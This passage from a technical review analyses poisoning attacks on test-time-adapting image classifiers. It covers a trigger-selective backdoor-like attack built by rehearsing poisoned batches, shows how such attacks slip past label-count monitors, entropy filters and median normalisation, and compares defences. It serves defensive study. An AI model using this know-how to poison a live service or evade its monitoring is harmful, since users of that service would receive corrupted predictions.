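FCA did more harm than DIA on CIFAR-10-C and about the same on the other two datasets, without using any true labels. Rifat and colleagues suggest that FCA does not outperform DIA on those two because neural collapse is weaker when there are more classes.

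The FCA paper doesn't claim class-wise targeting, and the attack's loss contains neither a victim class nor a target label. The loss is the same whether a cat image is misclassified as a dog or a fox, if both are equally far from the centres. The paper also doesn't break the errors down by class, so its results can't show whether one label became too common. Nguyen and Nguyen later measured such an excess, but their experiment used a trigger and a target label, and the original attack has neither. They also list FCA as needing no access to user data, but the attacker computes the loss from the benign images in the batch and so needs other users' images, though not their labels.

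### When the label counts give a class-wise attack away

How much a class-wise attack stands out depends on the traffic. Nguyen and Nguyen write that it could trigger alarms especially when the victims' class is common, and a calculation bears this out. Suppose the attack sends a whole class, with share v, to a label that normally has share t, and the operator counts n independent predictions. The excess is nv, and chance makes the label's count vary with a standard deviation of √(n t(1 − t)). The excess therefore amounts to

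v√n / √(t(1 − t)) standard deviations

An operator who watches a hundred labels might wait until an excess reaches four standard deviations, to keep false alarms rare. Solving for n gives the number of inputs needed for the average excess to reach that level.

| Share of victims' class | Normal share of target label | Inputs needed | Batches of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 144 | 1 |
| 10% | 50% | 400 | 2 |
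| 1% | 1% | about 1,600 | 8 |
| 1% | 10% | 14,400 | 72 |
| 1% | 50% | 40,000 | 200 |

An attack on one class is relatively easy to detect in CIFAR-10-C, where the ten classes are equally common. Many real streams are less balanced. If 1% of the objects that a road camera classifies are stop signs, a batch of 200 contains about two, and an attack on stop signs in that batch alone is hardly easier to detect than two single-input attacks.

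The operator can also check whether a label has disappeared from the predictions. A class that makes up 1% of the traffic has only about a 1 in 23,000 chance of being absent from 1,000 inputs. If the target label is already common, this test needs far less data than waiting for an excess of that label. It works less well when some of the attacked inputs keep their correct labels, or when the model mistakes other images for the missing class.

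These figures again assume that the normal shares are known and constant, but the table also leaves out other inputs whose predictions the attack changes. If an attack on a class that makes up 1% of inputs also moved another 2% of all inputs, the excess would triple and the number of inputs needed would fall to a ninth. How far class-wise attacks spread therefore matters most for rare classes, where nobody has measured it.

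### Whether the poisoned images look suspicious

Inspecting the incoming images can catch different attacks than counting labels does. An attack that changes only one prediction can use obviously odd images, while one that distorts the whole label distribution can use images that look normal.

When Wu and colleagues let each pixel value change by at most 32 on a scale of 0 to 255, an attack with five poisoned images on ImageNet-C was about as successful as with no limit. With a limit of 8, which makes the altered image almost indistinguishable from the original, the attacker needed 32 poisoned images for nearly complete success, compared with 16 with no limit.

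Limiting the attack may weaken it more when the goal is general disruption. With 20 unrestricted images, DIA raised TeBN's error on ImageNet-C by 31 points. When Rifat and colleagues ran it with 40 images and a limit of 8, the error rose by 8 points. They used a differently trained version of the same network, so the limit may not explain the entire difference.

The attacker also doesn't have to keep the change small, because the operator never sees the original image. The altered image only has to fit in with the others. Wu and colleagues used this by adding artificial snow or fog to clean pictures and adjusting the flakes or haze to make the attack work. They then submitted these images among pictures that already had the same kind of weather. With 20 such images, the attack succeeded in 60% to 68% of trials in snow and 72% to 84% in fog, depending on the adaptation method. Unrestricted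 images had succeeded in every trial. The rates again appear to rest on 25 trials each, so the true rate behind a result of 64% could be anywhere from about 45% to 80%, and the difference between snow and fog may be chance.

The attack on randomly assigned batches relies on identical copies, which an operator could find by comparing file hashes, however well each image is camouflaged. This check doesn't require true labels or human inspection.

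## Changing predictions only for inputs that carry a trigger

The trigger-selective attack that Nguyen and Nguyen published in May 2026 is based on backdoor attacks on model training, but the attacker does not tamper with the model before deployment.

### A backdoor in a clean model

According to the survey *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020), in the most common kind of ordinary backdoor, an attacker adds poisoned examples to the training set, and the model learns to connect a trigger with a label. *AdaptGuard* (2023) traces the method to BadNets, an attack that added a pattern of bright pixels to the corner of handwritten-digit images. A backdoored model handles images without the trigger normally, so it passes ordinary tests, and the same trigger works on any image.

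In Nguyen and Nguyen's attack, the connection between trigger and label appears only when the attacker's images distort a batch. *Test-Time Detection of Backdoor Triggers for Poisoned Deep Neural Networks* (Li, Xiang and colleagues, 2021) describes defences that inspect a finished model and reconstruct the trigger from it. An operator who ran such an inspection before deployment would find nothing, because the model has no backdoor at that point. *AdaptGuard* also describes repairs that prune the neurons responsible for a backdoor, but this model has no such neurons.

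Investigating a wrong answer afterwards is also harder. An image that sets off an ordinary backdoor will normally do so again when an investigator resubmits it, but an adapting service would probably give the image its usual label once the attacker had stopped. To reproduce the error, the investigator would need a record of the whole batch and of the model's parameters when the error occurred.

### Three groups in one batch

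Each batch mixes images from benign users, victim users and the attacker, but only some of the victims' images carry the trigger. The attacker wants the model to give those images the target label and keep its usual predictions for all the others.

The trigger is added to the victims' images outside the service, so the attacker never needs to see those images or any other user's data. The attacker has grey-box access and works from the initial model throughout.

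The attacker's images must be in the same batch as the victim's image, whereas a planted backdoor works even on an image submitted alone. The experiments provide no evidence that a triggered image would receive the target label in a batch without the attacker's images. The first version of the paper lists this requirement as a limitation and says that the attacker might need favourable timing, some influence over how the service schedules requests, or a large number of queries. The revised version no longer lists it as a separate limitation, although the attack still requires a shared batch.

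### Rehearsing on the public model

The attacker prepares the poisoned images in advance by simulating the attack on a local copy of the initial model. In each simulation, the attacker randomly splits their own images into three groups. Some receive the trigger and stand in for the victims' images, some carry the alterations that the attacker is developing, and the rest are left unchanged to stand in for ordinary users' images. The attacker passes all three groups through the model in one batch, checks how strongly it predicts the target label for the triggered images, and adjusts the alterations to strengthen that effect. A second objective discourages changes to the model's predictions on the unchanged images.

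The images' roles and the proportions of each role change from one rehearsal to the next, so the alterations can't depend on one particular set of other images in the batch. This is a form of meta-learning, which optimises something across many small tasks so that it will also work on a new one. Here, the new task is a live batch of images that the attacker has never seen.

An attack through shared statistics can be selective, even though every unaltered image undergoes the same shift and rescaling in any one channel of the first layer that the attack disturbs. Images with the trigger start from different activations, and the network's later steps can turn the same shift into different outcomes. Nguyen and Nguyen don't give a numerical example, but a simple one shows how this could work.

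Suppose two ordinary images have normalised activations of −1.2 and −0.8 in one channel, and adding the trigger to an image raises its activation there by 0.6. The triggered versions then have activations of −0.6 and −0.2. The network next replaces negative numbers with zero, so without an attack the channel outputs zero for all four images. Now suppose the poisoned images shift the whole channel up by 0.7.

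| Image | Before the attack | After the attack | Passed to the next layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary 1 | −1.2 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Ordinary 2 | −0.8 | −0.1 | 0 |
| Triggered 1 | −0.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Triggered 2 | −0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If the later layers treat this channel as evidence for the target label, only the triggered images move towards that label. In real networks, the attack also affects benign images, even though the attacker aims to change predictions only for triggered ones. On CIFAR-10-C, average accuracy on benign images fell from 73.8% to 43.7% under the attack.

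The rehearsal transfers to the live service mainly because it recomputes the batch's means and variances, a step that many adaptation methods share. Like Wu and colleagues' simplified attack on single images, it does this without simulating any particular method's parameter update. It also helps that the service starts from the public parameters and that one update usually changes them only slightly.

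The rehearsal also depends on the attacker's own images resembling those of other users. An attacker who rehearsed with photographs taken in sunshine would predict less accurately how the model responds to a batch of foggy ones.

### How often the trigger works

In the main experiments, the attacker supplies half of each batch of 200 images, and about ten images (5% of the batch) carry the trigger. Nguyen and Nguyen tested five adaptation methods (TENT, RPL, EATA, SAR and DeYO) with two triggers, a patch in the corners of the image and a faint wave pattern across the whole image. The table gives the share of triggered images that received the target label, showing the lowest and highest values across the five methods. "Adapted" marks older attacks that Nguyen and Nguyen modified to use triggers.

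| Dataset and trigger | No attack | Su and colleagues, adapted | Rifat and colleagues, adapted | Nguyen and Nguyen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C, wave | 2.9–3.1% | 22.8–37.7% | 52.0–63.3% | 89.6–95.9% |
| CIFAR-10-C, patch | 2.8–3.6% | 32.7–60.6% | 50.2–59.0% | 79.3–93.3% |
| CIFAR-100-C, wave | 0.1% | 30.2–41.9% | 43.7–54.5% | 66.9–81.5% |
| CIFAR-100-C, patch | 0.8–1.0% | 64.8–77.8% | 71.0–80.8% | 88.0–93.5% |
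| ImageNet-C, wave | 0–0.1% | 37.1–54.1% | 86.7–96.0% | 95.2–97.0% |
| ImageNet-C, patch | 0.1% | 21.0–32.7% | 72.0–85.7% | 88.5–92.5% |

The new attack's success ranged from 66.93% to 96.99%. The trigger alone did almost nothing.

In their original form, the older attacks had success rates close to those without an attack, at 5% to 9% on CIFAR-10-C, at most 0.4% on CIFAR-100-C and zero on ImageNet-C. Nguyen and Nguyen then placed the older loss functions inside their own rehearsal procedure. With the wave trigger on CIFAR-10-C, this raised the average success rate of Rifat and colleagues' attack from 7% to 57%, compared with 92% for the new attack. On ImageNet-C, the same change raised it from zero to 91%, compared with 96%. Rehearsing with triggered images therefore accounts for most of the new attack's advantage.

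The comparison on ImageNet-C may be uneven. The new attack's figures are averages over 15 kinds of corruption, but the adapted older attacks may have been tested only on Gaussian noise. Their percentages fit fractions of about 100 images, and the same image counts fit the new attack's separate results for Gaussian noise. If they were tested only on that noise, the fair comparison is with the new attack's 97% to 100% there, which would widen its lead.

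The wave trigger worked better on CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C, but the patch trigger did better by 12 to 21 points on CIFAR-100-C. The patch may have had an advantage there because it raised the target label's rate from 0.1% to 0.9% even without any poisoned images.

The revised version of the paper adds a trigger from WaNet, a backdoor attack that warps the image so slightly that a person is unlikely to notice. With this trigger, the success rate ranged from 80.8% with TENT to 99.7% with SAR, so the paper's attack doesn't need a mark that people can see.

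### Harder and easier conditions for the attacker

The attack works best on heavily corrupted inputs, which are what operators install adaptation to handle. On CIFAR-100-C with the wave trigger and TENT, the attack's success rate rose from 55% at the mildest level of corruption to 77% at the most severe. The rate was 45% for changes in brightness, which do little damage to a picture, and 76% for reduced contrast. Heavy corruption probably leaves the model's correct predictions with narrower margins, so a smaller shift can overturn them.

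The choice of network made a larger difference. The CIFAR results in the main table come from ResNet-32, a fairly small network. Nguyen and Nguyen also ran the attack on ResNet-50, which they otherwise used only for ImageNet-C.

| Dataset and trigger | ResNet-32 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C, wave | 89.6–95.9% | 40.6–76.1% |
| CIFAR-10-C, patch | 79.3–93.3% | 37.2–72.7% |
| CIFAR-100-C, wave | 66.9–81.5% | 54.2–68.1% |
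| CIFAR-100-C, patch | 88.0–93.5% | 81.6–92.3% |
| ImageNet-C, wave | 98.2–99.3% | 95.2–97.0% |
| ImageNet-C, patch | 90.7–91.8% | 88.5–92.5% |

A success rate of 37% is well below anything in Nguyen and Nguyen's main table, although they describe success as consistently high with both networks. If an operator used EATA or DeYO to adapt ResNet-50 on images like those in CIFAR-10-C, the attack would cause the intended misclassification on fewer than half of the triggered images. The comparison also counts against the suggestion that extra normalisation layers help an attacker, because ResNet-50 has more of them than ResNet-32.

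Attack success also varied with the adaptation method. With ResNet-32 on CIFAR-10-C, SAR had the lowest accuracy without an attack and the highest attack success, while TENT and EATA had the highest accuracies and the lowest attack success. Perhaps methods that change the parameters more reduce attack success by moving the live model further from the copy the attacker practiced on. But TENT had the second-highest attack success on ResNet-50, so the pattern may be a coincidence.

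All of these figures come from one research group, and there seems to be no independent replication yet.

### When the attacker has less than half the batch

Controlling half of every batch is a generous assumption, so the revised paper includes tests in which the attacker's share varies from batch to batch between 10% and 50%. When every share in that range was equally likely, average success fell to about 60%, compared with about 9% and 14% for the two older attacks. When most shares were close to 10%, it fell to about 38%, and the older attacks stayed below 10%.

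An average over varying shares hides how poorly the attack does in the least favourable batches. If success rises linearly with the attacker's share and reaches 90% when the attacker has half the batch, a 60% average implies success of about 30% at a 10% share. This estimate is rough, and the relation may not be linear. The lowest constant share tested was 20%, where the new attack was still about 3.6 times as successful as Rifat and colleagues' attack and 12.5 times as successful as Su and colleagues'.

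A success rate of 30% or 38% could be enough for an attacker who needs only one wrong answer and can keep trying without consequences. That rate would be of little use to someone who needs a particular image to pass a particular check.

How easily an attacker can supply half of a batch depends on how the service fills its batches. If a service receives 20,000 images a day from ordinary users, the attacker would have to send another 20,000 to supply half of every batch all day. Traffic would double, which the operator would probably notice even if the images came from many accounts.

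A short burst is more realistic. If the service fills its batches in order of arrival, ordinary users take about seven minutes to supply 100 images. An attacker who sends another 100 in that time supplies half of the batch and adds 0.5% to the day's traffic. The burst doubles traffic while it lasts, but traffic to many services jumps by more on a normal day. The attacker needs to know, to within a few minutes, when the triggered image will arrive. An attacker who drives a marked car past a camera knows this, but it is usually hard to predict when a camera will capture a sticker left on a road sign.

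Shuffling makes a burst ineffective. If the service collects a day's images and assigns them to batches at random, an attacker who sends a tenth of the total will supply between 6% and 14% of nearly every batch. The chance of supplying half of a batch is negligible. The drawback is that users must wait for their answers until the service has collected enough images to mix.

### How the trigger gets onto someone else's image

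Nguyen and Nguyen suggest adding the trigger either as a patch on an object that is then photographed or as a digital mark made before the image is submitted. The triggers in the main experiments fit the digital method better. The patch always sits in the corners of the image, whereas a sticker on a car would vary in position, size and angle. A wave across the entire image would be even harder to produce with a physical object, although something in front of the lens might do it. The experiments apply the trigger in software and identically to each image, so they don't show how well the attack tolerates glare, distance or a sticker that is half out of view.

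Other triggers might suit a camera better. *BATT* (2022), a study of backdoors planted through training data, uses spatial transformations that could happen in the physical world, such as turning an object by a set angle. Such a trigger adds no foreign mark to the image, and BATT argues that people find the results more natural than patches. It is unknown whether such a trigger would work through test-time adaptation. The attacker has to be able to separate the activations it produces from those of ordinary images, which may be difficult because users often turn objects by accident.

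Someone who can put a mark on a victim's image could also try a simpler evasion attack, designing a mark that fools the public model without poisoned images, heavy traffic or a shared batch. The advantages of the trigger-selective attack are that the mark can be almost any pattern, including a harmless-looking or invisible one, and that the attacker can switch the effect off by no longer sending images. The published comparisons are with other attacks on adaptation, so they don't show how much these advantages matter against a well-designed evasion patch.

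### Dependence on batch normalisation

The rehearsal relies entirely on the batch's shared mean and variance. If the network normalised each image separately, adjusting the poisoned images would not change the rehearsed predictions for the triggered ones, so the attacker could not use those predictions to improve the attack.

All five methods in the main experiments use batch normalisation and update its scale and shift parameters. The results therefore don't cover services whose networks normalise in other ways, even if those services also adapt to their users' images. An attacker might still be able to attack such a service through its parameter updates by simulating the entropy step as well. That would take more computation, and the attacker would have to guess which adaptation method the operator uses. The attacker might no longer need to share a batch with the victim, however, because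 a changed parameter also affects later batches. No such attack with a trigger appears to have been published.

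## How defences fare against each goal

An operator can defend an adapting model by screening the inputs, making the batch statistics harder to shift, slowing the parameter updates or starting from a more robust model. Most of these defences suit some attacker goals better than others. They block attacks without raising an alarm, so an operator who wants to detect attacks still needs a monitor that works without labels.

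### Filtering out uncertain inputs

Su and colleagues tested an entropy filter like the one in EATA. An image contributes to the parameter update only if its prediction entropy H satisfies

H < 0.05 · ln K

where K is the number of classes. With ten classes the limit is 0.115, so the model has to put about 98% of the probability on one class. On CIFAR-10-C, adding the filter to plain entropy minimisation cut the error under NHE, whose images leave the model undecided, from 73.9% to 35.9%. Under BLE, whose images are confidently wrong, the error fell only from 54.1% to 46.2%.

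*MedBN* (Park, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) found that DIA's images also pass such filters. In its tests, each batch of 200 images included 40 poisoned ones, which clustered at low entropy in both the targeted and untargeted versions of the attack. After EATA's filter, or a similar one that discards images with a low top probability, poisoned images still made up at least 15% of the remaining images, down from 20%. If a filter kept all 160 benign images, 15% would mean that about 28 of the 40 poisoned ones got through.

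The trigger-selective attack also gets past the filter, because its poisoned inputs have lower entropy than benign ones. In Nguyen and Nguyen's tests on CIFAR-10-C, it succeeded about as often against EATA as against TENT, which has no filter. The success rates with the patch trigger were 80% against EATA and 79% against TENT, and with the wave trigger they were 90% against both.

Filtering also comes too late to protect the batch statistics. The operator can't calculate an image's entropy until the image has passed through the network, and by then it has already contributed to the mean and variance shared by all images in the batch. The operator could run only the accepted images through the network again, but this would nearly double the computation.

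It is unclear how much, if at all, the filter reduces accuracy. A strict threshold also keeps many benign images out of the update, and Su and colleagues don't give the filtered model's error without an attack. In their main tests, EATA had a slightly lower error than TENT without an attack, so filtering need not reduce accuracy much, although EATA differs from TENT in other ways too.

### Removing the trigger

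Trigger purification cleans each image before the model classifies it. Februus (Doan et al., 2020), a defence against ordinary backdoors, finds the region of an image that most influences the prediction, cuts it out and fills the gap. It depends on the attacker having marked a limited area of the victim's image. Only a trigger-selective attacker does this, so the defence can't help against the other three goals.

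Nguyen and Nguyen tested Februus on CIFAR-10-C with the patch trigger. Across five adaptation methods, it cut the share of triggered images that received the attacker's label from between 79% and 93% to between 51% and 66%, a drop of 27 to 30 percentage points for each method. One possible reason the attack still often worked is that the trigger places a patch in each of the four corners, so cutting out one region could leave the others in place.

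The published test doesn't include the wave trigger, which covers the whole image. Cutting out a region would leave most of the wave intact, so Februus would probably be less effective against it. Nguyen and Nguyen also don't report how Februus affects accuracy on benign images. In an ordinary photograph, the most influential region is often the object itself, and the prediction then depends on how well Februus fills in the region it removed.

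### Mixing in statistics from training

An attacker can't change the means and variances that the model stored during training. Wu and colleagues therefore mix them with those of the current batch:

μ = τ · μ(training) + (1 − τ) · μ(batch)

σ² = τ · σ²(training) + (1 − τ) · σ²(batch)

The layer uses only the batch's statistics when τ = 0, as in TeBN, and only the stored ones when τ = 1. The defence weakens every attack that works through the statistics, whatever the attacker's goal.

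In the earlier example with four activations, image C's normalised value fell from 0.45 to −0.19 when the sender of image D raised D's activation to 16. Suppose the stored mean and variance are both 5 and τ is 0.6. The mixed mean is then 5.8, the mixed variance is 14.6, and C's value is (6 − 5.8) / 3.82 = 0.05, just above zero. Mixing weakens the attacker's influence but doesn't cap it. If D's activation rose to 24, the mixed mean would be 6.6 and C's value would again fall below zero.

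Wu and colleagues also compared each layer's statistics with and without DIA in a network with 53 normalisation layers. The statistics barely changed in most layers but changed a great deal in the last few. The team therefore used only the stored statistics in the last layers and kept τ = 0.6 in the rest.

These defences were tested on single-input attacks. With 20 poisoned images in a batch of 200 from ImageNet-C, the attack always succeeded against the undefended model. Mixing and late-layer protection together cut the success rate to about half. With 40 poisoned images and the last 16 layers protected, the success rate fell by only about 20 percentage points.

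The loss of accuracy depends on how far the operator takes the defence. The results below are for one of the models that Wu and colleagues tested on CIFAR-10-C without an attack.

| Statistics in use | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Batch only (τ = 0) | 86.5% |
| τ = 0.6 | 86.5% |
| τ = 0.6, stored statistics in the last 8 layers | 85.5% |
| τ = 0.6, stored statistics in the last 16 layers | 82.2% |
| τ = 0.8 | 84.9% |
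| Stored only (τ = 1) | 74.9% |

Moderate mixing did not reduce accuracy, but accuracy dropped quickly beyond that. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the right settings are hard to choose without knowing the shift in advance. For example, an operator whose camera is in fog doesn't have the labels needed to find the point where accuracy starts to fall.

### Replacing the mean with the median

A single extreme value can move a mean as far as an attacker likes, but it can barely move a median. Park and colleagues use this in median batch normalisation (MedBN), which replaces the two batch statistics with

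η = median of the activations

ρ² = mean of (activation − η)²

In the four-image example, the median is 5 before and after the change to D. (This median is the midpoint of the two middle values, which makes the comparison easier. Park and colleagues take the upper of the two when the number of values is even.) C's normalised value falls from 0.45 to 0.17 but stays positive.

Their theorem states that the median's displacement stays finite as long as the attacker controls less than half of the values. If the combined median is itself one of the attacker's values, benign values must lie on both sides of it, because the attacker has too few values to fill either half. The median therefore lies between the smallest and largest benign values.

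A finite displacement can still be large. If an attacker who controls a share a of the values pushes them all to one extreme, the median moves to the 0.5 / (1 − a) quantile of the benign values. For normally distributed activations, this gives the following limits.

| Attacker's share | Benign percentile at the new median | Displacement in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56th | 0.14 |
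| 20% | 63rd | 0.32 |
| 40% | 83rd | 0.97 |
| 50% | No limit | No limit |

The selective attack in the earlier example needed a shift of 0.7 in one channel. By this calculation, an attacker would need to control about 34% of the batch to move the median that far.

The theorem also covers only the centre. The variance ρ² is still computed as a mean, so a single extreme image can inflate it without limit and push the other images' activations towards zero. Park and colleagues tested a median-based measure of spread too, but kept the mean because the median-based measure, though a strong defence, substantially reduced accuracy.

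MedBN was tested on the three usual datasets with seven adaptation methods and four attack scenarios, including targeted and untargeted attacks. The paper reports that it was more robust than the alternatives in every case, with a negligible loss of accuracy when there was no attack, and that earlier defences designed for TTA had limited effect. The main attacker in these tests knew the model, the defence, the batch and its labels.

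The trigger-selective attack still succeeded most of the time against MedBN. In Nguyen and Nguyen's tests on CIFAR-10-C, its success rate fell by 5 to 16 percentage points but stayed between 72% and 84%, even though the attacker had prepared the images on a model with ordinary batch normalisation.

Nguyen and Nguyen attribute MedBN's protection mainly to gradient masking. An attacker who optimises images directly against MedBN gets little guidance, because a small change to any value other than the median doesn't move the median. An attacker who works on the ordinary model avoids this problem, and the resulting shifts carry over to the median. If they are right, a test with a better-informed attacker can make the defence look stronger than it is. However, Park and colleagues also considered an adaptive attack designed to get around the defence.

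Another possible explanation is the attacker's share of the batch. Nguyen and Nguyen's attacker supplies half of the batch by default, which is the point where the theorem stops applying, while poisoned images made up 20% in Park and colleagues' filter tests. Running the trigger-selective attack against MedBN at a 20% share would help to separate the two explanations, but Nguyen and Nguyen report results at that share only for undefended models.

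### Slowing the parameter updates

Weight averaging and random restoration limit how quickly a model's parameters can move away from their original values. They are suited to defending against attacks whose harm has to build up over many updates, such as an untargeted attack from separate batches.

In Su and colleagues' version of weight averaging, a second model supervises the updates of the one in service. After each step, its parameters become

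0.999 × their old value + 0.001 × the current model's value

If the current model jumped to a bad setting and stayed there, the averaged model would take about 690 updates to move halfway to that setting. Random restoration resets each parameter to its original value with 1% probability at every step, so after 69 steps it has reset about half of them at least once.

Su and colleagues added these practices one after another to plain entropy minimisation on CIFAR-10-C, with half of the stream poisoned. They also tested data augmentation, which penalises the model when its predictions for an image and an altered copy differ. The table gives the error on benign images.

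| Practices in use | BLE | NHE |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 43.8% | 43.8% |
| Entropy minimisation | 54.1% | 73.9% |
| With an entropy filter | 46.2% | 35.9% |
| With a filter and augmentation | 24.0% | 20.1% |
| With a filter, augmentation and weight averaging | 20.2% | 19.8% |
| With all of these and random restoration | 20.4% | 20.3% |
| Random restoration alone | 29.7% | 50.7% |

The last row presumably includes the entropy step, since restoration can't affect a model that never changes.

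Augmentation made the largest difference against BLE. Su and colleagues suggest that altering a poisoned image changes the precise form that makes it harmful. Weight averaging made little difference in the table, but they added it after the other practices had removed most of the damage, so the order of the tests may hide its effect. Restoration helped on its own but added nothing when combined with all the other practices.

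An error of about 20% is close to TENT's 19.7% without an attack. The attack may still have done some harm, because CoTTA, which combines augmentation, averaging and restoration, had an error of 16.5% without an attack. That figure also suggests that these techniques needn't reduce accuracy when there is no attack, although processing altered copies of the inputs takes extra computation.

CoTTA's resistance has limits even against untargeted attackers. On ImageNet-C, the plain attack, which only pushes images away from their true labels, harmed CoTTA more than any other attack did. When the poisoned batches arrived within a short period, it raised CoTTA's error from 62.5% to 72.4%. The error of ROID, the other method that held up well on CIFAR-10-C, rose from 50.4% to 59.8%.

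CoTTA also did better than MedBN or Februus against the original trigger-selective attack. Nguyen and Nguyen found that CoTTA cut the attack's success rate to about 13% with either trigger, compared with about 3% without an attack. A modified attack regained a success rate of about 41%. At 13%, five independent attempts would have about a 50% chance of at least one success.

Nguyen and Nguyen credit weight averaging for this result, but that explanation seems incomplete. Their attacker prepares images by simulating their effect on the batch's statistics, and weight averaging doesn't change how the model normalises images in a shared batch. Nguyen and Nguyen tested CoTTA as a whole, so some of the protection may come from its other components.

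### Starting from a more robust model

The operator can also start with a model that is harder to mislead. In adversarial training, the developer trains the model on images altered to fool it, usually to protect it against evasion attacks. Wu and colleagues reasoned that these images also shift the normalisation statistics during training, so the model should learn to tolerate such shifts. Operators can download models already trained this way.

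In single-input attacks on ImageNet-C with eight poisoned images, two adversarially trained models cut DIA's success rate by about 80 percentage points. With 32 poisoned images, or 16% of the batch, the attack again succeeded more than 70% of the time. Adding statistic mixing at τ = 0.6 lowered the success rate to about 20% with 20 poisoned images.

Adversarial training lowers accuracy mainly on uncorrupted images. On uncorrupted CIFAR-10, four adversarially trained models scored between 85% and 88%, compared with 95% for a standard model, and on CIFAR-100 the gap was 11 to 18 points. Adapting with TENT recovered part of the lost accuracy, but TeBN, which Wu and colleagues used for most of their defence tests, recovered almost none. On ImageNet-C, the adversarially trained models were about as accurate as the standard one after adaptation.

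Other ways of strengthening the source model helped much less. AugMix and DeepAugment, two training methods that make classifiers more tolerant of corruption, lowered DIA's success rate from 99.5% to 98.4% and 96.0% respectively, with ten poisoned images under TeBN.

Choosing a network without batch normalisation doesn't remove the risk either. Wu and colleagues tested a network with group normalisation, which normalises each image separately, and adapted it with TTT, which learns from image rotation. When 40 of the 200 images in a batch were upside down, the error on the benign images rose from 14.5% to 25.4% on CIFAR-10-C.

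### Blocking an attack and detecting it

An operator who only blocks attacks may never learn that anyone has tried, and the attacker can keep looking for a version that works. With monitoring alone, the operator may find out after the first victims have received wrong answers. Restoring the original parameters removes any lasting damage to the model, but it doesn't correct predictions already sent.

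A service could combine the two by holding back each batch's predictions until a monitor has checked them, then reclassifying suspicious batches with the original parameters and stored statistics. Using stored statistics lowers accuracy by 11.6 points for the CIFAR-10-C model in the table of statistics above. If false alarms affected 5% of batches, the average loss would be about 0.6 points. The combination would help only when the monitor detected the attack, and it could easily miss a trigger-selective one.

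Some blocking defences also produce information that a monitor could use. A sudden rise in the number of images an entropy filter rejects could reveal NHE, though not BLE. With MedBN, the operator could record the gap between each channel's mean and median. In the four-image example, this gap grows from 0 to 2 when D changes. Ordinary activations can also be skewed, so the operator would need a baseline for comparison. An attack that moved the mean and median together would barely change the gap. These suggestions follow from how the defences work and would need testing against real attacks.

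### Results for each goal

The evidence is uneven. Nguyen and Nguyen designed the trigger-selective attack and ran all the tests described above of defences against it. In the table, "untested" means neither they nor Wu, Su, Park and their colleagues report a separate result for that combination. Error rates are for CIFAR-10-C unless marked otherwise.

| Defence | Untargeted | Single-input targeted | Class-wise targeted | Trigger-selective |
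|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy filtering | Error cut from 74% to 36% for uncertain inputs, 54% to 46% for confident ones | Many poisoned inputs pass | Untested | Little or no protection |
| Trigger purification (Februus) | No trigger to remove | No trigger to remove | No trigger to remove | Success cut from 79–93% to 51–66%, patch only |
| Training-time statistics, mixed in and in late layers | Limited effect reported for earlier defences as a group | Success cut from 100% to about 50% on ImageNet-C with 20 poisoned inputs | Untested | Untested |
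| MedBN | More robust than the alternatives compared | More robust than the alternatives compared | Untested | Success still 72–84% |
| Weight averaging, as part of CoTTA | Error up by less than 5 points under NHE and BLE; up by 10 in the worst case on ImageNet-C | Untested | Untested | Success cut to about 13%; about 41% for a modified attack |
| Random restoration alone | Error cut from 74% to 51% under NHE, 54% to 30% under BLE | Untested | Untested | Untested |
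| Adversarially trained source model | Untested | Success cut by about 80 points with 8 poisoned inputs, but above 70% with 32, on ImageNet-C | Untested | Untested |
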